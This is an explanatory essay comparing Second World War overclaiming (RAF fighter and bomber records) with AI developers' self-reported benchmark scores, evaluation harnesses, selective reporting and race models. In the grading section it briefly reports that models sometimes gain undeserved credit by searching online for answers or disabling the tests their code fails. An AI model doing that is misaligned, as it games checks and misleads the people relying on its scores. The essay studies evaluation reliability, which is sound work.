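# How reliable are capability claims made under competitive pressure? The wartime record and AI developers' own evaluations

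## What a capability claim is and how it can be checked

A capability claim is a statement, usually with a number, of how well a weapon or an AI model performs. On 15 September 1940, during the Battle of Britain, the Royal Air Force (RAF) credited its pilots with destroying 183 German aircraft, but German records show 56 losses that day (Devitt, *Citizen Airman 2*, 2020). In September 2026 the AI developer OpenAI announced its model *GPT-6 Astra* and reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI models) of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the same model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard test software.

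Both numbers came from an interested party, meaning someone who gains when others believe the claim. The RAF was fighting for the country's survival while a sympathetic but neutral United States watched, and OpenAI was competing with other AI developers for customers. Only the RAF's figure was wrong. ARC Prize also obtained 99.9% once it let the model keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compress long histories. The two scores came from testing the same model under different conditions.

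### The four parts of a claim

A capability claim has four parts: what counted as success, which attempts were included, what the conditions were, and who did the counting. A change in any of these can change the reported number even if the weapon or model stays the same.

Counting successes requires a definition of success. Air Chief Marshal Sir Hugh Dowding, who led the RAF's Fighter Command, described the definition he used in a despatch printed in The London Gazette (1946). Intelligence officers questioned pilots individually after combat, and the totals of aircraft destroyed included only those recorded as "Certain", not those marked "Probably Destroyed" or "Damaged". In the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a bug report from a real software project and succeeds if its repair makes the failing tests pass without breaking others. The benchmark does not check whether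 the project's maintainers would want the repair.

The denominator of a success rate is the number of attempts it counts. A bomber force that flies 100 missions, drops bombs on 60 of them and hits the target on 45 can truthfully report a success rate of 75% of the missions on which it dropped bombs, or 45% of all missions. A bare count such as 183 aircraft has no denominator, so it doesn't show how often attacks succeeded. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of trouble with the test infrastructure. A score of 70% on 477 problems becomes about 67% if the missing 23 count as failures. Refusals also make it unclear what to count. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, explains that when safety filters kept a prompt from reaching Claude Fable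 5, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, outside testers could mark the task as failed or let an older model answer it. The resulting score measures either one model with its filters or two models working together.

Conditions for a weapon include the weather, the target and the enemy's resistance. For a model, they include the test software, the computing effort and the safeguards in force. OpenAI's launch table gives the highest score achieved at any effort setting, and OpenAI cautions that its research environment may produce slightly different output from the product people use. Armed forces address such differences with operational tests, which are run under realistic conditions by users or an independent office instead of the maker.

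On 15 September, a squadron leader and a flight lieutenant collated all the claims that came in by 7 p.m., in time for the BBC's nine o'clock news. Devitt, following the historian Alfred Price, adds that the RAF had neither the time nor the resources to check the claims' accuracy. The AI equivalent is the self-reported score, a benchmark result that the model's own developer measured and published. If somebody else runs the test, it is a third-party evaluation.

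### How an AI score is produced

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the parts of an evaluation. A task has defined inputs and a criterion for success, each attempt at it is a trial, and a grader scores the result. The evaluation harness is the software that gives the model its tasks and tools, records what it does and adds up the grades. It is separate from the agent harness, which lets a model take actions such as editing files. A test of an AI agent therefore evaluates the model and the agent harness together.

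Evaluations differ even in how they word the question. GPQA-Diamond is one of the simplest benchmarks, with 198 multiple-choice science questions and four options for each. But Epoch AI found that widely used test programs give the model different instructions and different temperatures, a setting that controls how random its answers are. When Epoch AI varied both for a single model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain on so short a test. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about three percentage points for a score of 77% on 198 questions. A lead of one or two points is therefore very weak evidence that a model is better than its rival.

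On longer tasks the harness matters much more. Epoch AI reports that switching harnesses changed SWE-bench Verified results by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a larger effect. Scores can also depend on how requests are sent to the model. The developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, between two ways of sending its model the same requests.

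Models also answer differently from run to run, so the number of attempts affects the score. If a model has probability *p* of solving a task on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in *k* tries (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Its chance of succeeding every time (pass^k) is *p*^*k*. If *p* is 75%, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 is about 42%.

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so retries help less than they would if every task were equally hard. OpenAI reports that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software, in a single attempt and 68.7% within four. If the model had had a 55.9% chance of success on each attempt at every task, it would have solved 96% within four attempts. Its failures must have been concentrated in tasks that it could seldom or never do.

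The model's answers must then be graded. Program code can do this quickly and cheaply, but it can reject a correct solution that takes an unexpected form. A second AI model can judge open-ended work, but its verdicts vary and need to be calibrated against human ones. Expert human graders set the standard, but they are slow and expensive. Grading errors can make a score too low or too high. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking task after it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer. Models can also gain undeserved credit by searching for the answers online or disabling the tests that their code fails. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine governments and the European Union, lists both in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).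 Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can raise a score even when the model does not misbehave during the test.

When developers release a model, they gather such results in a system card, a document on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports advances in coding and scientific reasoning, and describes safeguards that stop the model from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A system card is much fuller than a press release, but readers cannot always check its claims. Researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula reviewed the card for an earlier pair of models in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. They concluded that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest scores, some of which depended on internal test software, large amounts of computing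 power or settings unavailable to the public. They found similar practices across the industry.

### Error, selection and falsehood

An inflated number can come from honest error, from selective reporting or from deliberate falsehood.

The RAF's count contained many honest errors. Nine pilots from five squadrons each claimed the same Dornier bomber on 15 September, and headquarters logged nine victories. Dowding knew that two fighters sometimes fired at one aircraft without noticing each other. He expected damaged German aircraft that never got home to balance out these double claims, but the RAF claimed 2,692 aircraft over the whole battle, and German records contain 1,733 losses. The overclaiming ratio (successes claimed divided by successes later verified) was about 1.6 for the battle and 3.3 for 15 September. Critics can be selective too, and quoting only the figure for 15 September makes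 the RAF's counting look about twice as bad as it was over the whole battle.

Selective reporting can mislead even when every published number is correct. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4o. OpenAI's launch post compared the model's score of 88.7%, reached with a prompt that made it reason step by step, with rivals' scores obtained without such a prompt. Under the rivals' method, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. Selection can also make chance look like a gain. If a developer tries six equally good settings whose results vary independently with a standard deviation of three points, the best result will be nearly four points too high on average. A developer can report that result in good faith. The International Network's guide tells testers to tune their settings on one part of the questions and report results only from another, and ranks failure to do so among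 the most common and consequential testing mistakes.

A false claim is a deliberate falsehood only if the claimant knew better, which outsiders can rarely show. Dowding thought he could show it of the Germans, who he wrote might have been deceived about British losses but must have known that they were lying about their own. He was hardly a neutral judge, but the distinction is useful because a false statement about something the speaker can easily count is harder to excuse than one about something glimpsed in combat. Among AI developers, Chan considers outright fraud rare and specific benchmark figures almost always correct, though this is one researcher's judgement from 2024 and not a tally of cases. If he is right, repeating a developer's test under the developer's own settings will usually confirm the number, and most of the inflation will come from the choice of tests and settings.

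### Checks from the weakest to the strongest

Checks differ in how much they leave in the claimant's hands. In rough order of strength, they are:

1. The claimant's word alone, in a communiqué or a press release.
2. The claimant's word with an account of the method, as in a system card. A battle damage assessment, the military's estimate of what an attack destroyed, belongs here when the attacking service makes it.
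3. A repeat of the test by an outsider who has the same tasks and the public version of the model. It can expose a wrong number, but contamination will raise the second score just as it raised the first.
4. An audit, in which outsiders read internal records and question staff.
5. Comparison with evidence that the claimant did not create, such as wreckage or the enemy's loss records. This can settle a count, but often late: a British minister gave Parliament the German figures in May 1947, more than six years after the battle.
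6. A test that the claimant does not control, where somebody else chooses the tasks, sets the conditions and does the counting.

Audits vary so much that they span several rungs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for AI companies, which correspond fairly well to the sources of inflation. An audit at the lowest level lasts a few weeks and largely takes the company's statements at face value, so it finds only glaring problems. At the second level, auditors spend months inside the company and rerun a sample of its internal tests, which lets them catch cherry-picked results. At the third, they would have unrestricted access for years, which would expose most concealment. Only the highest level, with continuous verification that extends to the computing hardware, could handle a company determined to deceive its auditors. In January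 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged the lowest level achievable immediately, expected the second to become practical that year, and considered the top two not yet feasible. On that timetable, an AI audit can find mistakes and some cherry-picking but cannot rule out fraud.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began offering a test of the strongest kind in July 2026. Under its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, NIST (2026) runs models on data their developers cannot see, which guards against contamination. The scheme is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can decline to take part, and its first three tasks all concern image analysis. Common rules for ordinary benchmark runs are also new. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which NIST published as draft guidance in January 2026, describes consistent practices as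 "only beginning to emerge".

### Capability claims and safety claims

People who make capability claims usually gain from a high score, while people who make safety claims, such as that a model gives no real help to a would-be maker of biological weapons, usually gain from finding little capability. Each side in a war has a similar incentive to report few losses of its own. Dowding noted that British statements gave the number of pilots saved from lost aircraft, but that many of those pilots were too badly wounded or burned to fly again soon, if ever.

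Developers back many safety claims with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause serious harm. A clumsy prompt, too few attempts, missing tools or a refusal recorded as inability would spoil a benchmark score, but here such flaws work in the developer's favour because a low score supports the safety claim. Drawing out what a model can do is called elicitation, and the International Network warns that without it testers may underestimate abilities that the model has but does not display under default settings. An outsider can challenge a high coding score by repeating the developer's test, but has to put more effort into elicitation than the developer did to challenge a low danger score.

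The right statistic also depends on whether the claim is about a product or a threat. A customer who needs reliable service cares about pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. Pass@k, the chance that at least one succeeds, makes a product look more reliable than it is, but it is the more prudent measure of a threat because an attacker needs only one working exploit.

Developers sometimes have an incentive to find strong capabilities, even dangerous ones. A strong hacking result is a warning, but it is also a selling point to people who defend computer systems. OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra as state of the art in cybersecurity and stated in the same announcement that the model meets the "Critical" threshold for cyber risk in the company's own safety framework.

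A stricter standard of proof guards against exaggeration when a developer claims that a product works, but it can make a model look safer when the study tests for a dangerous capability, as it did in an OpenAI study that Chan describes. The study tested whether GPT-4 helped people with five stages of making a biological weapon. OpenAI treated the stages as five separate hypotheses, which made the standard of proof five times stricter, and reported no statistically significant effect. Chan argues that the stages were parts of one task and that the combined effect was significant.

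## Why competition can inflate performance figures

A capability claim can be too high even when everyone who contributed to it was honest. Competition makes this more likely because it leaves less time for checking and rewards whoever reports the highest number.

### Errors made in good faith

Suppose a weapon attacks 100 targets and destroys 10 of them. Observers report 95% of the real successes and mistake 15% of the failures for successes. On average they report 9.5 real successes and 13.5 false ones, or 23 in all, so the overclaiming ratio is 2.3. If the weapon destroys 50 targets, the same observers report 55 on average and the ratio falls to 1.1.

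More generally, let *s* be the true success rate, *d* the share of successes that observers report, and *f* the share of failures that they report as successes. The reported rate is *ds* + *f*(1 − *s*). The overclaiming ratio is this rate divided by *s*, or *d* + *f*(1 − *s*)/*s*, which grows without limit as *s* approaches zero.

| True success rate | Reported success rate | Overclaiming ratio |
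|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% | 15.8 |
| 10% | 23% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 55% | 1.1 |
| 75% | 75% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 87% | 0.97 |

Equally careful observers therefore overrate weak weapons the most. They would report a 15% success rate for a weapon that never worked, and would slightly underrate one that worked nine times in ten. Their reports also make weapons look more alike than they are. A weapon that succeeds half the time is five times as reliable as one that succeeds a tenth of the time, but its reported success rate is only 2.4 times as high.

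Pressure for good news can lead observers to accept doubtful cases, which raises *f*. If *f* doubles to 30%, the weak weapon's reported rate rises from 23% to 36.5%, while the strong one's rises only from 55% to 62.5%.

A commander who knew the error rates could calculate the true rate, *s* = (*r* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*), where *r* is the reported rate. But small errors in *f* change the result a great deal. If the reported rate is 23% and *f* is somewhere between 10% and 20%, the true rate could be anything from 15% down to 4%. Multiple-choice tests have the same problem in a milder form. A model that knows the answers to 10% of the four-option questions in GPQA-Diamond and guesses the rest will score 32.5% on average. Readers can allow for that because they know how often a guess succeeds, but nobody knows the equivalent rate for a pilot glancing back at a smoking aircraft.

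Several people can also claim the same event, each with good reason. Suppose fighters shoot down 60 aircraft, of which 30 are hit by one pilot each, 20 by two, and 10 by three. If every pilot claims every aircraft he hit and saw fall, there will be 30 + 40 + 30 = 100 claims, and the ratio of claims to losses will be about 1.7. This ratio is the average number of claimants per aircraft, so it rises as more pilots attack the same aircraft. The Dornier that nine RAF pilots claimed was an extreme case.

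Questioning pilots one at a time cannremove such duplicates, because each account is true as far as the pilot knows. Somebody has to match the claims by time and place. If observers duplicate false claims as often as true ones, the two errors multiply, so ratios of 2.3 and 1.7 combine to about 3.8. A tally of software flaws found by a team of AI agents would be inflated in the same way if two agents reported the same flaw and nobody merged the reports.

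### Choosing what to report

Scores vary from run to run, and a developer that runs a test several times can publish the highest. If the runs are independent and their scores follow a normal distribution, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the model's true average. The best of five is 1.16 above it, the best of ten 1.54 and the best of a hundred 2.51. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the best of five runs is on average about 2.9 points too high and the best of ten about 3.85.

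The standard error for a score of 75% on 300 questions is 2.5 points. Repeat runs on the same 300 questions usually vary less than that, because a model gets the easiest ones right and the hardest ones wrong nearly every time. The scores of different versions of one model also tend to be correlated. If the correlation is *ρ*, the gain from picking the best version is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Developers select in this way when they try private variants of a model on a public leaderboard and reveal only the best one.

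Readers can make the same selection by looking only at the leader. If ten developers have equally good models and each runs a test once, the top score will be 1.54 standard deviations too high on average. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed the equivalent problem in auctions of oil rights, known as the winner's curse. Each bidder's estimate of the oil's value may be right on average, but a bidder is more likely to win after overestimating. Milgrom notes that bidders can protect themselves by bidding less and gathering more information. Readers of benchmark tables can likewise mark down the leader's score and wait for a second run.

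Selection is hard to correct for when nobody recorded the number of tries. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) describes this problem among analysts who use AI assistants. Each time analysts ask for a refinement, they get another of the many results the data could support, though the request feels like a step towards the right answer. They stop at a result that satisfies them, often in good faith, and by default an auditor has no record of the others to check.

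The choice of denominator can inflate a success rate without any luck. Suppose that aircraft A flies 100 missions, drops bombs on 40 of them and hits the target on 32, while aircraft B flies 100 missions, drops bombs on 90 and hits the target on 63. A's maker can count only the missions on which bombs were dropped and truthfully advertise a success rate of 80% against B's 70%, while B's maker can count all missions and advertise 63% against 32%. The argument over the F-117 stealth aircraft's record in the 1991 Gulf War was partly about such a choice. Leaving out failures that make up a tenth of all attempts multiplies any success rate by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Unlike false reports of success, this raises the rates of strong and weak systems in the same proportion.

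People also look harder for mistakes in results that disappoint them. Suppose that a model completes 60 of 100 tasks and that the grader misjudges 5% of good solutions and 5% of bad ones. The grader fails three good solutions and passes two bad ones, giving a score of 59. If the developer rechecks only the solutions marked as failures, it recovers the three good ones but misses the two bad ones that passed, raising the score to 62. The score was one point too low and is now two points too high, even though every correction was right.

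Developers sometimes stop checking a result once it beats a rival's score. Suppose that a model's true average on a test is 70%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs, and that a rival has published 72.5%. A developer that treats every lower result as a sign of a fault, and reruns the test until it beats the rival, will need about six runs on average. The score it publishes will average 73.8%. If the rival follows the same rule, it now has a higher score to beat.

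### When the figure becomes the goal

Two well-known laws describe what happens to a number once people's fortunes depend on it. The American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in the 1970s that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be to distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, originally held that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording and notes that later writers have read it much more broadly. The paper itself applies the law to cases where people use a metric to improve a system until improving the metric further does no good or does harm.

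Campbell's examples included the body count of the Vietnam War. The US military introduced it to replace estimates of enemy casualties that nobody could verify or believe. It included only bodies the enemy left on the battlefield and was meant to err on the low side. But the military also used it to judge battalions, and having bodies to count became a goal. Campbell saw the massacre at My Lai as a result of this. He also described a school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught pupils the answers to specific questions, and an outside evaluator caught them.

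Campbell thought people were right to trust Chicago's census figures more than its vote counts, even though elaborate precautions protected the vote counts and very few protected the census. Votes decided jobs, money and power, while until recently few political decisions had depended on the census. By the same reasoning, a benchmark that nobody advertises may be more trustworthy than a famous one with better security.

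Goodhart's law can apply even when nobody falsifies the figure. A developer that trains a model to do well on a coding benchmark may report an accurate score that no longer indicates how useful the model is for other programming.

### A model of rivalry and care

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how rivalry affects the care competitors take. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

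If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, each must decide whether to cut its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε*. The cut raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*. The cut also adds a risk of *ε* in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/*n*. Gain and loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that number exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. Teams therefore take less care when there are more of them or when enmity is greater, and more care when a larger *µ* makes skill more important than corner-cutting.

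If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the biggest risks. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins and its care depends on its lead over the runner-up, *Δ*. It chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, up to 1, which means that a team barely in front takes almost no care. With *µ* = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

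| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams in their model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's strength. Public knowledge, however, is not always worse than private knowledge.

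The model does not include performance claims, and it applies to them only if checking a figure, like taking a safety precaution, uses time in which a rival could get ahead. If so, developers will check least when they are level. The formula for public information also suggests that exaggeration can reduce safety, an effect the paper does not discuss. If *e* = 1, a leader who is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6. If an inflated claim by the runner-up persuades the leader that the gap is only 0.3, the leader cuts safety to 0.3.

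These results depend on the model's assumptions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in the model hurts all firms equally. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a shared catastrophe need not restrain everyone, however large it is, because players in its model lose so much by coming second that they deploy early anyway. It is also an assumption that racers sacrifice safety for speed, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) acknowledges about its own argument.

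### Why honest reporting can pay

Some economists are much more hopeful that sellers who know more than their customers will disclose what they know. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that may hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent or be vague, but may not lie, because the buyer can count the apples after the sale and enforce a guarantee. If the seller promises "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. A seller who expects buyers to reason like this does best to reveal the exact number, even when it is low and there is no competitor.

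The same result follows if buyers start out less suspicious. Suppose they assume a silent seller has 50 apples, the average. Every seller with more than 50 then speaks up, which leaves an average of 25 among the silent. Sellers with more than 25 now have a reason to speak, and so on until only sellers with empty boxes stay silent. Economists call this process unravelling.

Milgrom proved a similar result for a salesman who may conceal any of several pieces of data but not misreport them. If the buyer can tell when something is missing, the salesman reveals everything that matters to the purchase. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only *k* facts. The salesman then reports the *k* most favourable, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst fact reported.

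In that second case, the published figures are inflated but the buyer is not fooled. Suppose a developer has ten test results, spread evenly at random between 0 and 100, and publishes the best three. They will average about 82, and a reader who does not know about the other seven will accept that figure. A reader who knows there were ten tests can infer that the other seven scores fall below the lowest published one, about 73, and so average about 36. This gives an average of 50 for all ten, which is correct.

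### Where honest reporting breaks down

The argument for full disclosure fails if claims are difficult to check. Grossman's example is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which patients can't easily verify. In wartime, claims about targets deep in enemy territory can't be checked because the targets are out of reach. Many AI claims are easier to check, because an outsider with access to a public model can repeat a benchmark run. The theory therefore gives some support to Chan's judgement that developers' specific benchmark figures are almost always correct. It gives less reason to trust scores that depend on unreleased models or private tests.

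Readers also learn little from silence if the claimant might have nothing to disclose. Suppose that developers' scores would be spread evenly from 0 to 100, but half of the developers never ran the test and cannot prove that they didn't. Developers that scored below about 41 then do better by staying silent, because readers can't tell them from those that never ran the test and value every silent developer at about 41. If only a tenth skipped the test, the cut-off falls to about 24. Rules that require disclosure may not help if nobody can detect a breach. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* cites He and Bu (2026), who studied 5.2 million papers in 5,114 academic journals and found that 70% of the journals had adopted policies on disclosing the use of AI, but only 0.1% of papers from after 2023 disclosed any AI use.

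Full disclosure also depends on readers being sceptical about missing information, and experiments suggest that many are not sceptical enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which senders chose whether to reveal private information. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were too trusting about what they had not seen, at least when they got no repeated feedback, and senders accurately predicted, on average, how receivers would react. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) reviewed evidence from healthcare, education and finance and found that full voluntary disclosure, known as unravelling, often does not occur. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) argues that AI suppliers can highlight favourable benchmarks and under-report limitations and safety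 risks.

Even a claimant who must report every result can gain by choosing the test. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow imagine a prosecutor who must report the full result of an investigation to a judge. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and without further evidence the judge would acquit them all. The prosecutor can pick an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the 60 people it incriminates are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all, even knowing exactly how the investigation worked. A developer that picks its own benchmarks has some of the prosecutor's power even if it publishes every score.

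Competition can discourage laboratories from disclosing their findings. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory with verified evidence that its AI has a dangerous capability. A public warning helps defenders protect themselves, but a rival may infer from it that the laboratory has made progress, and speed up. The laboratory reports with probability (*b* − *Kx*)/*C*, where *b* is its benefit from reporting, *K* its loss if the rival speeds up, *x* the chance that the rival does so, and *C* the highest possible cost of preparing a report. If *b* = 2, *C* = 10 and *x* = 0.5, a laboratory with little to lose (*K* = 1) reports 15% of its findings, and one with a valuable lead (*K* = 2) reports 10%. In a close race, the laboratories furthest ahead would therefore report the smallest share of their findings.

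Rivals may also dismiss a warning as advertising. Ding recalls that in April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that uncertainty about private costs can even reverse the usual bias, leading people to disclose bad news systematically.

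Rivals can sometimes make up for readers' lack of scepticism. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) found that competition between informants is not generally enough to bring out the truth when the person deciding is naive or poorly informed. It can be enough if the informants' interests are sufficiently opposed, because one will want to reveal what another wants to hide. Enemies in war have opposed interests, but neither can easily prove to outsiders what happened to its aircraft without giving away secrets. AI developers can test one another's public models and have strong reason to expose a rival's false score, but they have much less reason to expose a lenient grader or test program that raises all their scores.

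### What theory leaves unmeasured

These arguments don't show how large the inflation is in practice. The ratio of 2.3 came from assumed error rates, and the 3.9 points came from assuming a standard deviation and ten runs. The race model's probabilities depend on quantities, such as enmity, that nobody has measured. *Against racing to AGI* warns readers to rely only on the order of the numbers in its payoff tables.

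The ratio of claimed to actual successes also does not show why the claims were too high. A ratio of about 2.3 can arise when a weapon works a tenth of the time and observers mistake 15% of its failures for successes. It can also arise when an average of 2.3 pilots claim each downed aircraft, even if every pilot reports accurately, or when a headquarters invents 13 victories for every 10 real ones. Telling these causes apart requires matching individual claims with individual losses.

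## Second World War claims compared with photographs and enemy records

In August 1941 David Bensusan-Butt, an economist on the staff of Churchill's scientific adviser, compared what RAF bomber crews had reported with what their cameras had photographed. Most of the crews who believed they had attacked their targets had been more than five miles away. After the war, British and American officials compared the claims of fighter pilots and submarine captains with German and Japanese loss records. The claims were between one and a half and three times the recorded losses, though some of the gap came from the rules for counting.

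### Photographs from RAF bombers

At the start of the war, Bomber Command had little evidence of where its bombs fell beyond its crews' reports. In October 1940 its commander, Sir Richard Peirse, estimated that one in three of the aircraft he sent on shorter raids attacked the primary target, and one in five on longer raids. Air Ministry planners were more optimistic in April 1941, when they proposed attacking railway yards in and around the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, on clear moonlit nights. They assumed that two-thirds of the bombers would attack the target, with an average aiming error of 600 yards, and that about 16% of the bombs carried to the target would hit it. The planners thought this conservative, because Bomber Command was claiming that 80% of its aircraft had attacked their primary targets on that month's moonlit nights. On 9 July the Air Staff ordered Peirse to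 carry out a version of the plan.

Few bombers carried cameras at first. *Bomber Command in Crisis, 1941–42 Part I* (2015) reports 13 cameras suitable for night work in December 1940, 75 by March 1941 and 200 by September. Pilots disliked using them because they had to fly level over the target while the crew took the picture.

Churchill's adviser, Lord Cherwell, asked Butt to study the results. Butt examined 633 photographs, which his report rounds up to 650, from about 100 raids between 2 June and 25 July. He compared the places they showed with the crews' accounts and the operational summaries. He counted an aircraft as successful if it came within five miles of its target. A circle of that radius covers nearly 80 square miles, so a bomber could meet this standard even if all its bombs fell on farmland.

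These were his results for aircraft that Bomber Command had recorded as attacking their targets:

| Target or moonlight | Share that came within five miles | Overclaiming ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All targets | One in three | 3 |
| French ports | Two in three | 1.5 |
| Germany as a whole | One in four | 4 |
| The Ruhr | One in ten | 10 |
| Full moon | Two in five | 2.5 |
| New moon | One in fifteen | 15 |

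The ratios are highest where crews had the most trouble finding the target. This would be expected if a fairly steady share of the crews that missed it mistook another place for it. A test stricter than five miles would have raised all the ratios.

The "one in three" applies only to aircraft that claimed to have attacked. About a third of the aircraft sent out made no such claim, so only about 22% of all aircraft sent (two-thirds of one-third) came within five miles of the target. *Bomber Command in Crisis* gives this as one in five. Applying "one in three" to every aircraft that took off overstates the result by half. Some retellings give 5%, which is much too low to fit Butt's figures.

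Butt acknowledged that a banking aircraft or a late flare could make a photograph misleading, that some summaries were incomplete, and that he could not place every photograph on a map. Nearly half the photographs did not show the moment of bombing. He kept those because he could still compare the place they showed with the navigator's calculated position at the time, which tested navigation but not bomb-aiming.

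Air Vice-Marshal Saundby, Peirse's senior staff officer at Bomber Command, objected that the weather in June and July had been unusually bad and that the photographs covered only a tenth of sorties. He also suggested that squadron commanders gave cameras to the crews they trusted least. Sir Charles Portal, Chief of the Air Staff, thought inexperienced navigators had probably taken pictures too long after releasing their bombs. Peirse could not believe the figures because they could not account for the damage his force was known to have done.

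The weather objection became much weaker within two months. Bomber Command's new Operational Research Section reviewed the three months after Butt's report and found, according to *Bomber Command in Crisis*, that only 15% of aircraft had bombed within five miles of the target. That is worse than both of Butt's figures, the one for attacking aircraft and the one for all aircraft sent.

The sample size was not a serious problem either. For a proportion of one in three, 633 independent photographs give a standard error of about two percentage points. A biased choice of crews could matter more, but for 80% of all attacking aircraft to have come within five miles, the nine-tenths without photographs would have needed a success rate of about 85%, against 33% for those with them. The RAF also disagreed about the direction of the bias. Sir Arthur Harris, who took over Bomber Command in 1942, later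 wrote that squadron commanders gave the cameras to their best crews.

A bomber flying at 180 miles an hour takes 100 seconds to travel five miles, so late photographs can explain some near misses, but a crew directly over its target would have failed Butt's test only if it took its photograph very late. Peirse's argument about damage depended on the accuracy of damage estimates made during the same war, when nobody had been able to check the crews' claims.

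Portal also pointed out, in defence of his crews, that British trackers had found only 24% of German bombers reaching their target areas over Britain. This is a fair defence of the crews' skill, and it also makes Butt's figures easier to believe, since the Germans were having much the same trouble in the dark.

Bomber Command had examined photographs in April and June 1941, before Butt did, and both times found the crews' reports much too optimistic. Some crews also knew that their reports were too optimistic. The bomber pilot Robert Kee, later a historian, wrote in his diary of dropping incendiaries on "what we hoped was Hanover". On the night of 1 October, when the targets were Karlsruhe and Stuttgart, the British received reports of their bombers over 27 other towns, from Aachen on the Belgian border to Chemnitz in Saxony.

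### RAF fighter claims and German losses

Butt could show that a bomber was in the wrong place, but he had no German records of what it had hit. Officials eventually had German records for the Battle of Britain. Devitt reports that these records listed 643 German aircraft damaged between 10 July and 31 October 1940, as well as the 1,733 lost.

Even if every damaged aircraft in the German records had been a total loss, the Germans would have lost 2,376 aircraft, 316 fewer than the RAF claimed. This gap counts against Dowding's argument that damaged German aircraft that never got home would balance the double claims. In The London Gazette he called the resulting totals "perhaps not far out".

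The RAF claimed to have shot down 185 German aircraft on 15 September, according to the publisher's summary of Price's *Battle of Britain Day*, or 183, according to Devitt. The overclaiming ratio for the rest of the battle is about 1.5, less than half the ratio of 3.3 for that day.

Devitt attributes the difference to crowding, with RAF pilots getting in one another's way and claiming the same aircraft. They had been outnumbered for most of the summer, but in the first big action of 15 September, more than 250 RAF fighters met 25 German bombers and 120 escorts. In the second, 275 met 114 bombers and 490 escorts.

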